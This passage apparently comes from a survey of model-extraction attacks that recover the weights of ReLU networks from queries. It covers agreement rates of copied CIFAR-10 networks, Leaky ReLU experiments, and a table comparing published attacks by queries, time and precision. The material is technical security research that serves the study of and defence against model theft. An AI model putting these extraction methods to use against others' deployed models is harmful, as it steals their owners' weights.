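On two CIFAR-10 victims, the copies agreed with the originals on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs, which is far too low for an exact copy. On three measures, they still did better than copies made by distillation alone, so the recovered directions helped. On the two smallest artificial victims, agreement ranged from 98.90% to 99.92% across 40 runs, measured on 5,000 inputs that the attacker hadn't used for training or selection.

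A copy could agree closely with its victim even when its weights were wrong. When Biswas and colleagues ran the sign recovery without access to the victim's weights, it got more signs wrong, yet the final copies still agreed closely with the victims, apparently because training compensated for the errors.

Biswas and colleagues also tried networks with Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. On their largest artificial architecture, the attack recovered 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU, depending on the random seed, and none with ReLU. This is probably because a Leaky ReLU neuron always passes a signal to the next layer, so each bend contains information about all of a neuron's weights. The advantage didn't appear in every architecture and layer. These experiments used the victim's internal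 information, so they don't show that Leaky ReLU networks are easier to copy from labels alone.

### The attacks side by side

The table lists one or two representative results for each attack. "None" in the last column means that the attacker knew only the architecture and the answers to their queries.

| Attack | Network | Answers used | Queries | Time | Precision | Help received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
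| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | 784-128-1 | logits | 3 million | under 1 hour | outputs within 3 × 10⁻⁸ | none |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 2048-4-1, random weights | labels | 12 million | several hours or less | parameters within 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | none |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2025, signatures | CIFAR-10, 832 hidden neurons | mostly internal values | no total reported | 16 hours without sorting | usually 18 bits or more | gradients, neuron identities, exact earlier layers |
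| Carlini and colleagues, 2025, signs | same network | mostly internal values | no total reported | 8.5 hours (estimate) | all 832 signs correct | points, normals, neuron switches, exact earlier layers |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026 | MNIST, second layer of 64 neurons | labels | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours for signatures | parameters within 4 × 10⁻¹³ | exact first layer |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | MNIST, 4 hidden layers of 16 | labels | 5.3 billion | about 2 minutes after collecting bends | hidden weights within 10⁻⁵ | none |
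| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | MNIST, 6 hidden layers of 16 | labels | 106 billion | over 1 hour after collecting bends | hidden weights within 10⁻⁵ | none |
| Biswas and colleagues, 2026 | two CIFAR-10 networks | labels and internal values | not comparable | not comparable | 56% and 58% agreement | gradients, hidden activations, victim's weights |

The largest network in the table that an attacker copied completely from labels has about 14,100 parameters. Chen and colleagues also copied networks with more parameters, but these had at most four hidden neurons. The results for much larger CIFAR-10 networks all used information from inside the victim network.

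Nobody has run both the logit attack and a complete label-only attack on the same deep network, so no experiment directly measures how many more queries and how much more time an attack needs when the scores are hidden. The factor of 50 applies to a wide first layer under simple assumptions, and the much larger gap in queries per parameter comes from comparing networks of different shapes. In deeper networks, the number of bends matters more than the queries and time each one takes, especially if the networks contain the rarely switching neurons that Ito and colleagues found.
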